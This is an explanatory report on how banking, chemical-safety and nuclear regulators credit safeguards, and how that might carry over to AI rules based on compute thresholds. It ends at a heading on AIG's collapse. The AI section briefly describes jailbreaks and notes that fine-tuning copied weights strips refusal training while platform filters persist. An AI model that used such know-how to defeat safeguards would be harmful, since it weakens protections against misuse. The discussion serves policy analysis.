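# Regulatory credit for safeguards in banking, chemical safety and nuclear licensing, and what would carry over to AI

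## What it means for a safeguard to earn regulatory credit

Regulatory credit is a lighter requirement that a regulator grants a firm for having a recognised safeguard. A safeguard, which banking rules call a mitigant, is anything that lowers the chance or size of a harm without removing its source. A bank with collateral for a loan may hold less capital against that loan. Under American chemical rules, the owner of a tank may count the containing wall, or dike, around it when estimating how far a spill would spread. A company that wants to build a reactor may count a backup cooling system when it shows the regulator that the fuel would survive a burst pipe. In each case the regulator requires less even though the hazard remains: the borrower can default, the tank can leak and the core keeps producing heat.

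Since 2023, governments have been writing rules for the most capable AI models, and the same issue has come up. Developers add protections against misuse to their models, and lawmakers have to decide whether those protections should reduce a developer's duties, and by how much.

### Risk before and after the safeguard

If a furniture workshop that stores varnish has a fire once in a hundred years on average, and each fire destroys €400,000 of property, the expected loss is €4,000 a year. This is the unmitigated risk, meaning the risk before counting any safeguards.

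The owner now installs sprinklers, which limit the damage from a fire to €50,000 when they work. If they always worked, the expected loss would fall to €500 a year. Suppose instead that they fail in one fire out of ten. The average fire then costs 0.9 × €50,000 + 0.1 × €400,000 = €85,000, and the expected loss is €850 a year. This is the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the credited effect of the safeguards. Almost half of it comes from the rare fires in which the sprinklers fail, so the estimate depends heavily on the failure rate, which the owner has a strong incentive to understate.

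Banking rules use a similar phrase, "residual risks", with a different meaning. In the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, a chapter of the international rules for banks that central banks and supervisors have agreed, it means the new risks that a safeguard creates, such as the risk that a court will not enforce a pledge of collateral.

### Two places where credit can apply

Suppose the town classes every workshop with more than 500 litres of varnish as hazardous premises. Owners in that class must file a fire plan, admit an inspector once a year and store the varnish at least 20 metres from the nearest house. The class is a designation, which determines which duties apply. The 20 metres is a requirement, which sets how much an owner in that class must do.

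Sprinklers could earn credit against either the classification or the requirement. The town might let a workshop with sprinklers leave the class, or keep it in the class and cut the required distance to 12 metres. An owner who leaves the class also drops off the inspector's list, so if he later shuts off the water to save money, nobody from the town will find out until there is a fire. If the town only shortens the distance, the inspector still visits every year, which makes a mistake about the sprinklers easier to catch.

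### What a crediting rule has to settle

A crediting rule involves four design choices, the first two of which are eligibility and verification. Eligibility determines which safeguards earn any credit. The Basel Committee, for example, excludes securities that the borrower issued, since they offer little protection once that borrower is in trouble. Verification covers who checks that the safeguard exists and works, by what method and how often. Under the simpler of Basel's two methods for collateral, a bank must revalue the collateral at least every six months.

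An eligible, verified safeguard may still perform worse in use than it did in the test. Regulators allow for this with a haircut, a prescribed reduction in the value they assign to the safeguard. The town might test the sprinklers and credit the owner with 70% of the measured effect. Basel's more detailed method similarly adjusts the value of collateral for how much its price moves.

A credit cap limits the total credit, however good the safeguards are. Caps are needed because safeguards can fail together. If a building owner runs three sprinkler systems off a single water main, each can pass its own test, but one burst main disables all three. A haircut on each system's credit would still leave a large combined credit. Regulators often cap credit by setting a floor below which it cannot reduce the requirement. Under Basel's simpler method, the secured part of a loan generally keeps a risk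 weight (the percentage at which a loan enters the capital calculation) of at least 20%, even if the collateral would justify a lower one.

### Banks, chemical sites and reactors

Banking rules require a bank to weight what it could lose to each borrower by how risky that borrower is. The weighted total determines how much capital the bank must have, meaning funds that absorb losses before depositors suffer any. Collateral and guarantees can lower this requirement, but the bank remains subject to the rules.

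The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, sorts sites into a lower and an upper tier by the quantity of dangerous substances present. *The Seveso Directive 2012/18/EU* (2019), from the German environment agency Umweltbundesamt, puts the number of sites at more than 12,000. Building a dike doesn't change the quantity of dangerous substances, so it doesn't change a site's tier. The dike counts in the safety report, where the operator of an upper-tier site has to demonstrate that it controls its major hazards.

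To license a reactor, the applicant calculates how the plant would behave in each of a set of postulated accidents and how much radiation would escape. The safety systems that the regulator allows into the calculation lower the result, and so reduce the need for further equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adds a principle that works rather like a cap on credit. Its *Defense in depth* states that the plant needs several independent layers so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". The NRC (2016) traces the principle's nuclear use to the 1950s and quotes a 1957 report according to which a destroyed core would endanger the public only if two further lines of defence also failed. It is less clear how strict the cap is, since *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) found that users of the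 term had not always defined it consistently.

### The AI vocabulary

The models discussed here generate text, computer code and images, and consist largely of numbers called weights. California's law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter, adjusted in training, that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run or change the model.

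Many users never hold a copy of the model, because the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and offers access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) distinguish the model (the weights and the source code) from the system, which includes everything around the model, such as the API.

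Developers place safeguards both in a model's weights and in the system around it. Refusal training changes the weights by training the model further until it declines harmful requests. The surrounding system can include checks on who holds an account and filters, which are separate programs that screen the user's request or the model's answer and block what they classify as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets a harmful answer despite these safeguards.

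The location of a safeguard matters a good deal. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the refusal training but not the filter. They can then remove the refusals by fine-tuning, a further, much smaller round of training on material they choose. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, while controls on the platform around it can persist.

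### Why compute thresholds leave safeguards out

Several AI laws classify models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, puts the California and New York thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶. At full speed, one Nvidia A100, the chip Heim and Koessler use as their example, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so a thousand of them would need about a year to reach the EU threshold.

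Filters and refusals don't reduce the number of operations used to train a model. California's count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward), so refusal training adds to the total. The addition is small, as Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually about 1% of the main training run, but it could in principle put a model over California's threshold. A European developer can contest the presumption, but only with an argument about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

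*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says lawmakers chose such a measure mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, that the calculation is inexpensive, and that an outsider such as the data centre's owner can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Before training starts, there are no finished safeguards to assess.

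Compute is only loosely connected with risk. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates imperfectly with a model's prediction error, the error with the model's capabilities, and its capabilities with the risk it poses. Safeguards act mostly at the end of that chain, between what a model could do and the harm people manage to do with it, so a measure of compute cannot reflect them.

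A compute threshold also doesn't account for later changes that make a model more dangerous. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Ansari argues that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it does enough extra calculation while answering. That example is illustrative, not measured, but if it is even roughly right, a compute threshold can miss a dangerous model as well as overstate the danger of a well-protected one.

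### For and against giving credit

The case for credit is that the public bears the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, so a rule that ignores safeguards measures the wrong thing. If two developers train equally capable models with the same compute, a compute threshold gives both the same designation, even if one offers access only through an API with filters and account checks and the other publishes the weights for anyone to download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the related criticism that company frameworks and compute laws set out what developers must do as capability rises but include little about who may obtain that capability.

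Supporters of credit also argue that if better filters never reduce a developer's duties, the developer has one less reason to pay for them. This argument is weaker than it first appears, because a legislature can simply require safeguards. California does something close to this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they apply mitigations. But such requirements are poor at getting firms to go beyond what the law or their own framework demands, and credit could reward firms that do.

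Regulatory relief is more attractive when a rule covers more firms. In the American debate of late 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ operations would raise costs for smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he compared the cutoff with leading models, which are at roughly 10²⁷. His complaint was about the cutoff, not safeguards, but firms covered by a low cutoff would clearly want a way to earn lighter duties.

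One worry about credit is that the regulator gives up part of a requirement today in return for protection that has to work later, against people trying to defeat it. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found that the commercial technology for fifteen was already in production, but rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, with a second rater checking seven of the twenty, and most misuse does not involve a state. Still, they show that a regulator learns little from knowing that a safeguard exists until someone specifies the attacker.

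Promises can also be too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to apply safeguards so that a model's risk "remains at low or medium once mitigations have been applied". The company making this claim about residual risk also benefits from it. The evaluators gave the developer's framework 25% for how precisely it defined its deployment measures, because it did not tie them to particular thresholds or kinds of risk.

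The two sides are closer if deciding which models to regulate is separated from deciding what to require of their developers. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as an initial filter to identify models for the regulator's attention, then use evaluations to decide what protection the developer must provide. They would let developers drop early precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise uses compute to trigger further scrutiny, but not to make high-stakes decisions. Under this design, a safeguard could never exempt a model from the regulator's attention, but it could still affect what the regulator requires.

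Evaluators can measure a model's risk with or without its safeguards. Heim and Koessler recommend enhancing a model as far as possible, by fine-tuning and other means, to bring out its full capabilities, which comes close to measuring unmitigated risk. The framework with the "low or medium" undertaking rates the model with its safeguards in place. A legislative proposal of 30 November 2026 from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, would require both measurements. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the government could block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. To apply such a rule, an official would have to measure capability with the safeguards off and protection with them on, and would need a scale for judging whether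 the two match.

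## Which collateral and guarantees count in bank capital rules, and for how much

To find the minimum capital for a loan, a bank multiplies the exposure (the amount it could lose) by the borrower's risk weight and takes 8% of the result. A €100 million loan to a company with a risk weight of 100% needs €8 million of capital. The 8% is the same for every loan, so a safeguard can lower the requirement only by reducing the exposure or the risk weight. Collateral can reduce either, depending on the method the bank uses, and a guarantee can reduce the risk weight.

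Banks can calculate their capital requirements in two broad ways, according to the Bank for International Settlements, which publishes the Basel standards. Under the standardised approach, a bank looks up risk weights in the standards. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, it estimates some of the inputs with its own models.

CRE22 is the chapter on safeguards in the standardised approach. A bank that applies it checks whether a safeguard qualifies, marks down its value and then applies any floor. The Basel Committee forbids a higher capital requirement for a loan with a safeguard than for the same loan without one. The Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Credit risk mitigation (CRR) part* (2026), one regulator's version of these rules, requires a bank that claims credit to keep assessing and documenting the full credit risk of the underlying loan, so the bank still has an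 estimate of the unmitigated risk on file.

### Tests for collateral

The first test is legal. The documents must bind all parties and be enforceable in every relevant jurisdiction, and the bank must repeat its legal review as often as necessary to confirm that they still are. If a German bank lends to a Brazilian company against bonds in a Luxembourg account, it could have to check the law in all three countries. In Jersey, the regulator can ask to see the latest independent, written and reasoned legal opinion.

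The bank must also have the right to sell or take possession of the collateral promptly if the borrower defaults or becomes insolvent, or if a custodian holding the collateral fails. It must take whatever steps local law requires to secure its claim, such as registering it, and must have procedures for a prompt sale. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that any custodian keeps the collateral separate from the custodian's own assets.

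Some safeguards weaken in the same conditions in which the bank needs them, a problem known as wrong-way risk. The Basel Committee therefore allows capital credit only if the borrower's credit quality has no "material positive correlation" with the safeguard. This test rules out securities issued by the borrower or any related company. Harder cases depend on judgement, because CRE22 gives no figure for how much correlation is material. One such case is a shipping company that pledges shares in another shipping company, since a slump in freight rates would hurt both the borrower and the collateral.

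The rule against double counting stops a bank from claiming credit for a safeguard that the risk weight already reflects. For example, if a rating agency gives a bond a better grade because a third party guarantees it, a bank that takes its risk weight from that grade can't claim the guarantee again. A bank with both collateral and a guarantee on one loan must divide the loan into the parts covered by each and calculate the two separately. A second safeguard on the same part of a loan therefore generally earns no extra credit, even if it would help in practice.

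A bank also loses its capital relief if it doesn't publish the information that Basel's disclosure standard requires, however good the collateral is. Even when a safeguard passes every test, the supervisor can demand more capital if the bank poorly manages the risks its safeguards create, for example by relying too heavily on one kind of collateral.

Besides these general tests, CRE22 lists acceptable assets, including cash on deposit with the lending bank, gold, shares in a main stock index and debt securities that meet a minimum rating. Rating agencies grade debt from AAA downwards. Debt from companies and banks must usually be rated at least BBB−, the lowest investment grade, while government debt qualifies down to BB−, three grades lower. Resecuritisations, which repackage securities that are themselves claims on pools of loans, don't qualify. Machinery and unpaid invoices aren't on the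 list either, although many lenders accept both as security.

### Tests for guarantees

A guarantee gives the bank a promise rather than an asset to seize, so most of the conditions concern its wording. The guarantee must be a direct claim on the guarantor, and the bank must be able to pursue the guarantor without first suing the borrower. It must identify the loans it covers, so that nobody can dispute its extent. It must be irrevocable unless the bank fails to pay for the protection. It must also be unconditional, meaning that no clause outside the bank's direct control could release the guarantor from paying on time. A parent company's letter saying that it intends to support its subsidiary would fail these tests.

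To count, a guarantee must not allow the guarantor to cancel the cover unilaterally, shorten its agreed term or raise its effective cost because the borrower's credit quality has deteriorated. Otherwise, a bank could claim credit for years on protection that disappeared just before the borrower defaulted.

The guarantor also has to be eligible. Governments, banks, securities firms and other financial institutions under prudential supervision qualify if their risk weight is lower than the borrower's. Other companies, including the borrower's own parent, can qualify if they have an external rating and a lower risk weight. In countries that don't allow external ratings in regulation, the company must be investment grade on the bank's own assessment, have securities listed on an exchange and have a creditworthiness that isn't positively correlated with the loans it guarantees. If the company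 is the borrower's parent, the bank in such a country must consider the credit risk of the whole group. This group test seems the better one for a parent's guarantee, since a parent and its subsidiary often get into trouble together. Where ratings are allowed, the bank has only the general correlation test for this risk.

Once a guarantee qualifies, the bank applies the guarantor's risk weight instead of the borrower's to the guaranteed part of the loan. Suppose another bank, with a risk weight of 30%, guarantees €60 million of the €100 million loan. The risk-weighted amount falls from €100 million to 0.3 × €60 million + €40 million = €58 million, and the required capital falls from €8 million to €4.64 million. If the guarantee is in a different currency from the loan, a haircut of 8% reduces the protected amount to €55.2 million and raises the required capital to about €4.9 million.

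Substitution gives less credit than multiplying the borrower's and guarantor's default probabilities would. A bank with a guarantee loses money only if both fail. If the borrower has a 2% chance of default in a year, the guarantor has a 0.5% chance and the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.01%. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach*, the chapter for banks with their own models, rules out any allowance for this "double default" effect, and the guaranteed loan's risk weight can't fall below that of a direct loan to the guarantor. In the example, the bank gets credit for a reduction in default risk only to 0.5%, fifty times the chance that both fail. This strictness is sensible because multiplying is valid only if the two failures are independent, and a deep recession can cause both. The troubles of the insurer AIG and the bond insurers in 2008 are the best-known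 case of guarantors weakening when the banks needed them.

A guarantee may also exclude small losses. If the guarantor pays only for losses above €1 million, the bank must give that first €1 million a risk weight of 1,250%. Since 8% of 1,250% is 100%, the bank needs €1 million of capital for it. If a guarantee covers only the principal, the bank must treat the interest as unsecured.

### Why some credit default swaps earn less

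In a credit default swap, a seller agrees, for a fee, to compensate the buyer if a named borrower defaults or suffers another listed "credit event". A bank can use one like a guarantee, substituting the seller's risk weight for the borrower's. But the seller pays only for listed events, so CRE22 requires the list to include at least failure to pay, bankruptcy and similar events, and restructuring.

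In a restructuring, lenders forgive or postpone some of what a borrower owes and take a loss. This can happen without a missed payment or bankruptcy filing. If a credit default swap doesn't cover restructuring, the bank can lose money on the loan and get nothing from the seller. The Basel Committee therefore lets the bank count only 60% of the protection, up to a limit of 60% of the loan. A €100 million swap on a €100 million loan counts for €60 million, and so does a €200 million swap.

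For loans to companies, a swap that doesn't cover restructuring can still count in full if changing the loan's main terms requires every lender's consent and the company is in a country with a well-established bankruptcy code. The bank can then refuse to agree to a loss, and the borrower's remaining option is likely to be an event that triggers the swap. The rule therefore takes into account whether the gap in the contract could hurt the bank, but the 60% is a round number that doesn't vary with the borrower or the likely loss.

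The contract must also specify who decides whether a credit event has happened. The seller can't decide this alone, since it would be deciding whether it owes money. The Basel text allows the market's usual arrangement, in which a Determinations Committee independent of the seller decides and the buyer has the right to ask it for a ruling.

Banks get no capital credit for first-to-default swaps under CRE22. Such a swap covers a basket of borrowers, pays out when the first of them defaults and then ends. If a bank bought one to cover five loans of €20 million each, the first default would leave the other four loans unprotected.

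Refusing all credit looks harsh if defaults are independent. If each of the five borrowers has a 2% chance of defaulting in a year, the expected number of defaults is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, so the swap would cover about 96% of expected defaults. If the five always defaulted together, it would cover one default in five, or 20%. The swap's value depends almost entirely on how defaults are related, which the standardised approach does not measure. This may explain why the rules differ for banks with permission to estimate their own losses. Those banks can recognise first-to-default swaps, but not swaps that pay only on the second or a later default.

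### How haircuts work

Collateral that qualifies can still lose value before the bank sells it. Under the more detailed of the two methods, which Basel calls the comprehensive approach, the bank deals with this by calculating an adjusted exposure:

E* = max{0, E × (1 + He) − C × (1 − Hc − Hfx)}

E is the current exposure and C is the current value of the collateral. Hc is the haircut for the type of collateral, and Hfx is an extra haircut if the collateral and the loan are in different currencies. The haircut He applies when the bank has lent something whose price can rise, such as a security, and is zero for a cash loan. The bank multiplies the result, E*, by the borrower's risk weight and then by 8%.

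The Basel Committee prescribes the haircuts for a holding period of ten business days, meaning the time in which prices could move before the bank has closed out the deal. Other transactions need other periods. For a repo, in which one party sells a security and agrees to buy it back, the period is five days, because the parties revalue the collateral daily and top it up. For an ordinary secured loan it is 20 days, because the borrower usually has no duty to top up. The Jersey Financial Services Commission prints haircuts for the three periods, and a selection of the values looks like this:

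| Collateral | 5 days | 10 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in the same currency | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Government debt, AAA to AA−, up to 1 year left | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Corporate debt, AAA to AA−, 3 to 5 years left | 2.8% | 4% | 5.7% |
| Corporate debt, A+ to BBB−, 3 to 5 years left | 4.2% | 6% | 8.5% |
| Corporate debt, A+ to BBB−, over 10 years left | 14.1% | 20% | 28.3% |
| Government debt, BB+ to BB− | 10.6% | 15% | 21.2% |
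| Shares in a main index | 14.1% | 20% | 28.3% |
| Other listed shares | 21.2% | 30% | 42.4% |
| Extra haircut for a different currency | 5.7% | 8% | 11.3% |

The columns differ by a factor of √2, about 1.41, each time the period doubles. The general formula is

H = H₁₀ × √((N + T − 1) / 10)

where H₁₀ is the ten-day haircut, T is the minimum holding period and N is the number of business days between revaluations. For a secured loan with daily revaluation, N is 1 and T is 20, which gives √2. The square root comes from statistics: if each day's price change is independent of the last, the typical size of the total change grows with the square root of the number of days. In a crisis, prices often fall for days in a row, and the formula then understates the danger of a slow sale.

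Suppose the €100 million loan is backed by €80 million of AA corporate bonds with four years left, in dollars, and the bank revalues them daily. The bonds get a haircut of 5.66% and the currency one of 11.31%, so the bank counts

€80 million × (1 − 0.0566 − 0.1131) = €66.4 million.

That leaves €33.6 million exposed, for which the bank needs about €2.7 million of capital. It would need €8 million with no credit for the bonds, and €1.6 million if they counted at face value. The haircuts add about €1.1 million to the requirement, two-thirds of it because the bonds are not in euros. If the borrower pledged bonds in euros, the requirement would fall by about €0.7 million, so the bank benefits directly from a better safeguard.

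If the bank revalued the bonds only every 20 business days, the scaling factor would rise from 1.41 to 1.97, which would also raise the requirement, to about €3.1 million. In a country that doesn't allow external ratings, all investment-grade corporate debt of that maturity goes into one class, so the ten-day haircut on these bonds is 6% instead of 4% and the requirement is close to €2.9 million.

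Some haircuts depend on how the bank has managed its collateral. A margin call is a demand for more collateral after prices move, and the two sides sometimes disagree about the amount. If a bank has more than two unusually long disputes over the same group of trades within two quarters, it must double the holding period for those trades for the next two quarters. For a repo against the AA bonds, that raises the haircut from 2.8% to 4%. The disputes alone trigger the increase, because they suggest that the bank wouldn't get its collateral on time. The supervisor doesn't have to show that the bank lost money or overvalued the bonds. The holding period must also be at least 20 days for collateral that would be hard to sell in a stressed market and for any group of more than 5,000 trades.

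### Protection that ends before the loan

The calculation so far assumes that the pledge lasts as long as the loan. If it ends sooner, there is a maturity mismatch, and the bank multiplies the value of the protection, after the other haircuts, by

(t − 0.25) / (T − 0.25)

where t is the remaining life of the protection and T that of the loan, both in years. T can't exceed five, and t can't exceed T. Suppose the loan has five years to run and the pledge two. The fraction is 1.75 / 4.75, or 36.8%, so the €66.4 million shrinks to €24.5 million. The exposure is then about €75.5 million and the capital about €6.0 million.

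The requirement also rises as time passes, even if the collateral is unchanged and the borrower is healthy. A year later, the pledge has one year left and the loan has four, so the fraction is 20% and the bank needs about €6.9 million. When the pledge has three months left, the credit reaches zero. Protection with an original term of less than a year gets no credit from the start if it is shorter than the loan.

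Banks must assume that a loan lasts until the latest date on which the borrower could pay, including any grace period, and that the protection ends on the earliest date it could. If the seller of a swap can cancel it after two years, it counts as a two-year swap even if nobody expects a cancellation.

Because T is capped at five years, a five-year guarantee on a ten-year loan starts with both t and T equal to five, and so gets full credit although it covers only half the loan's life. The bank can count less of the guarantee as its remaining life drops below five years.

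### Floors under the requirement

The simpler of the two methods for collateral normally uses no haircut table. The bank gives the covered part of the loan the risk weight of the collateral, subject to the 20% floor. In the example, €80 million at 20% and €20 million at 100% give a risk-weighted amount of €36 million, so the capital requirement can't fall below about €2.9 million, slightly more than under the comprehensive approach. The Basel Committee cites the floor as its reason for not requiring a separate currency adjustment. Under the simple method, a pledge must last at least as long as the loan, so the two-year pledge would receive no credit and the bank would need the full €8 million.

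The floor has exceptions for the safest collateral. The risk weight can fall to zero for cash on deposit in the loan's currency. It can also fall to zero for government debt in that currency, if the debt itself has a zero risk weight and the bank first deducts 20% from its market value. Some repos with cash or such debt on both sides get a 10% risk weight, or zero if the other party is a central bank, a regulated bank or another "core market participant".

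The comprehensive approach has no equivalent floor, so a bank that takes enough collateral can eliminate the capital requirement for a loan to a risky borrower. About €120 million of the AA bonds, for example, reduces the adjusted exposure on the €100 million loan to zero. Protection against loss then depends on the eligibility tests and the haircuts, and if a court refuses to enforce the pledge, the bank will have no capital set aside for this loan.

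Banks that use the IRB approach can claim credit for a wider range of collateral. Their calculations include the loss given default, which is the share of a loan the bank would lose if the borrower failed to repay. In the simpler version of the approach, regulators set this share at 40% for an ordinary unsecured loan to a company and 25% for the part of a loan covered by physical collateral such as machinery. The collateral's value is first reduced by 40%, so if a company pledges €100 million of machinery for a €100 million loan, €60 million of the loan counts as covered. The loss given default for the whole loan is then 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 40% = 31%, compared with 40% without the machinery. Under the standardised approach, the same machinery would earn no credit.

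In the advanced version, the bank estimates the loss itself, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets a minimum for the estimate. For loans to companies, the minimum is 25% if the loan is unsecured, 10% if property or unpaid invoices fully secure it, and 15% if other physical assets do. The minimum for financial collateral is zero, so the result again depends heavily on the haircuts.

An output floor limits the combined effect of these estimates. The bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets with its own models and again with the standardised methods. Under the final Basel standard, it can't use a total below 72.5% of the standardised one. If its models give €50 billion and the standardised methods give €100 billion, it must use €72.5 billion. At 8%, this raises its capital requirement from €4 billion to €5.8 billion. The floor applies to the bank as a whole, so one group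 of loans can still have a very low figure if the figures for others are high enough.

The argument for the output floor is that a bank saves capital by underestimating its risks, and a supervisor can't easily check every model. The argument against it is that it can remove the reward for real reductions in risk. Suppose a bank at the floor persuades a borrower to pledge machinery. Its models show less risk, but its standardised total, and so its capital requirement, stays the same because machinery isn't eligible collateral under the standardised approach. Only safeguards that qualify under that approach still lower the requirement, so the eligibility list and haircuts in CRE22 matter almost as much to a bank at the floor as to one with no models.

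### Adoption in the EU, the UK and the US

The Basel standards have no legal force until governments and regulators adopt them, and the timetable has slipped repeatedly. The Basel Committee had set 1 January 2023 as the effective date of the revised CRE22. A later version, which includes a technical amendment of October 2025, takes effect on 1 November 2028.

The European Union has applied most of the final package since January 2025. It is phasing in the output floor, which stands at 55% in 2026 and is to reach 72.5% in 2030. The United Kingdom's version, Basel 3.1, starts on 1 January 2027, and its floor is also to rise gradually to 72.5% in 2030.

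The effects vary from bank to bank. Mok (2026), in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes*, reports that Barclays' risk-weighted assets will rise, which could erode relief in another part of its capital requirement, while Lloyds expects a double benefit.

In the United States the rules are still a proposal in early December 2026. Regulators published a first version in July 2023, withdrew it after heavy criticism, and issued a replacement on 19 March 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the central bank to vote on the final rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). The compliance date is less certain. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, noted in May that the draft contained no deadline, which makes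 it hard for banks' risk teams to secure resources for the work.

Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) estimates that the new proposal would cut the capital requirements of the big Wall Street banks by about 5%, whereas the 2023 draft would have raised them by up to 20%. The law firm Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* estimates cuts of up to 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for large regional banks and 7.8% for community banks. These totals cover the whole package, so they don't show whether collateral or guarantees will earn more credit. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* describes lower risk weights for mortgages, companies and consumers, along with new treatments of trading and operational risk, and those changes have little to do with safeguards.

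The proposal would also abolish the model-based calculation of capital requirements for the largest American banks. At present these banks calculate their requirement twice, once with standardised weights and once with internal models, and Holland & Knight explain that they must meet the stricter result. This is in effect an output floor of 100%, since internal models can raise the requirement but never lower it below the standardised one. The proposal would put these banks on a single, more detailed standardised method, leaving no modelled credit-risk requirement for an output floor to limit.

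One remaining dispute is over American banks' right to cancel many unused credit lines, such as those on credit cards, at any time. This safeguard currently counts in full, so banks hold no capital against those lines. The proposal would make them count 10% of the unused amount as exposure. For €1 billion of unused lines with a risk weight of 100%, that would mean €8 million of capital. According to Portfolio, the banks warn they might have to offer less credit, while the regulators reply that nobody can be sure banks would use the right to cancel in a period of market stress. The regulators' doubt is reasonable, because a bank that cuts off its customers in a recession may push some of them into default on what they already owe.

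## How credit protection from AIG and the bond insurers failed

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bought large amounts of protection against loan losses from the insurance group AIG and from bond insurers, also called monolines because guaranteeing debt was their only line of business. These companies had high credit ratings and put up little collateral, so the protection depended on their ability to pay. AIG survived because the US government rescued it, and most of the bond insurers went out of business.

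### Specific and general wrong-way risk

The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* divides wrong-way risk into specific and general. The risk is specific if the nature of the deal makes the other party owe the bank more as that party becomes more likely to default. For example, a company might sell a bank an option to sell the company its own shares at a fixed price. If the shares collapse, the company owes the bank the most when it is least able to pay.

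Wrong-way risk is general when changes in broad market conditions make the other party more likely to default. Suppose a bank insures a pool of home loans with a company that has invested heavily in property. A fall in house prices would hurt both the loans and the company's investments, even though nothing in the contract connects them.

### AIG's swaps for European banks

AIG sold credit default swaps, which insure the buyer against defaults, to European banks that wanted to reduce their capital requirements. *Regulatory Capital Transactions* (Habayeb, 2008), an internal AIG memo, gives the total for these swaps as $379 billion at the end of 2007, with $230 billion on company loans and $149 billion on home mortgages.

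Basel I, the international standard at the time, gave company loans a risk weight of 100% and claims on banks a risk weight of 20%. AIG sold the swaps through Banque AIG, a French subsidiary with a banking licence, so a buyer could use the 20% weight. This cut the buyer's capital requirement from 8% of the insured amount to 1.6%. The *June Oversight Report* (2010) of the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to monitor the bank bailouts, gives the example of a $1 billion pool of loans in which a junior slice takes the first $80 million of losses and AIG insures the remaining $920 million. The capital required for the insured part falls from $73.6 million to $14.7 million.

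Banque AIG passed the risk on to AIG Financial Products, the group's derivatives business, through matching contracts. The buyers therefore received a regulated bank's risk weight for protection that depended on a different company.

### Protection bought for the capital credit

Habayeb wrote that the banks bought the swaps for capital relief and had little interest in the protection. The fee depended partly on how badly the buyer needed the relief, and not at all on market measures of credit risk. In December 2007, AIG charged the German lender Hypo Real Estate 0.30% a year, which Habayeb attributed to the bank's strong need for capital relief.

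Such a fee can make sense even if the protection never pays out. Suppose a bank insures $1 billion of company loans and frees $64 million of capital. If capital costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, it saves $6.4 million a year and pays AIG $3 million.

The contract terms also suggest that protection was a minor concern to the banks. AIG left out borrowers and industries that it expected to cause trouble, and according to Habayeb the banks were happy to let it. A bank that was worried about losses would have wanted to insure those loans. The swaps had to last as long as the loans to earn the credit, but most buyers negotiated a right to cancel early, timed for the arrival of Basel II.

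Basel II, which took effect in the European Union on 1 January 2008, let banks hold less capital against the safest slice of a loan pool without buying protection. Within two months, banks had cancelled 16 swaps covering about $54 billion, although replacing them would have cost more than the banks were paying AIG. One of these swaps covered the pool with the highest default rate among the pools of company loans, 5.1%.

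Other banks kept their swaps because the new rules came in gradually. After a supervisor approved a bank's models, the bank's requirement typically couldn't fall below 95% of the old one in the first year, 90% in the second and 85% in the third. These floors were meant to guard against errors in the new models, but they also prolonged demand for swaps that reduced the old requirement. BNP Paribas told AIG in February 2008 that it still needed two of its swaps for this reason.

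Habayeb had an interest in presenting the buyers this way, because his argument that AIG didn't need to record a loss on the swaps was stronger if the banks planned to cancel them soon. One buyer, Danske Bank, later disagreed with his account. Its chief risk officer says in The Royal Gazette's *AIG rescue spared banks from $16b raise* that the bank wanted protection against losses on its mortgages, and that this protection in turn reduced its risk-weighted assets. BNP Paribas had also required AIG to post collateral on its two swaps because its exposure to AIG was growing. Still, it is hard to see why banks that valued the protection would have cancelled it when it was cheap and markets were getting worse.

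The banks had a reasonable case for using the swaps, because Basel I required as much capital for the safest slice of a pool as for the rest, and the swaps may have corrected a requirement that was too high. But a buyer who only wants the regulatory credit has little reason to check whether the guarantor can pay. That leaves the checking to the regulator, who in this case accepted a banking licence as sufficient evidence.

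### What brought AIG down

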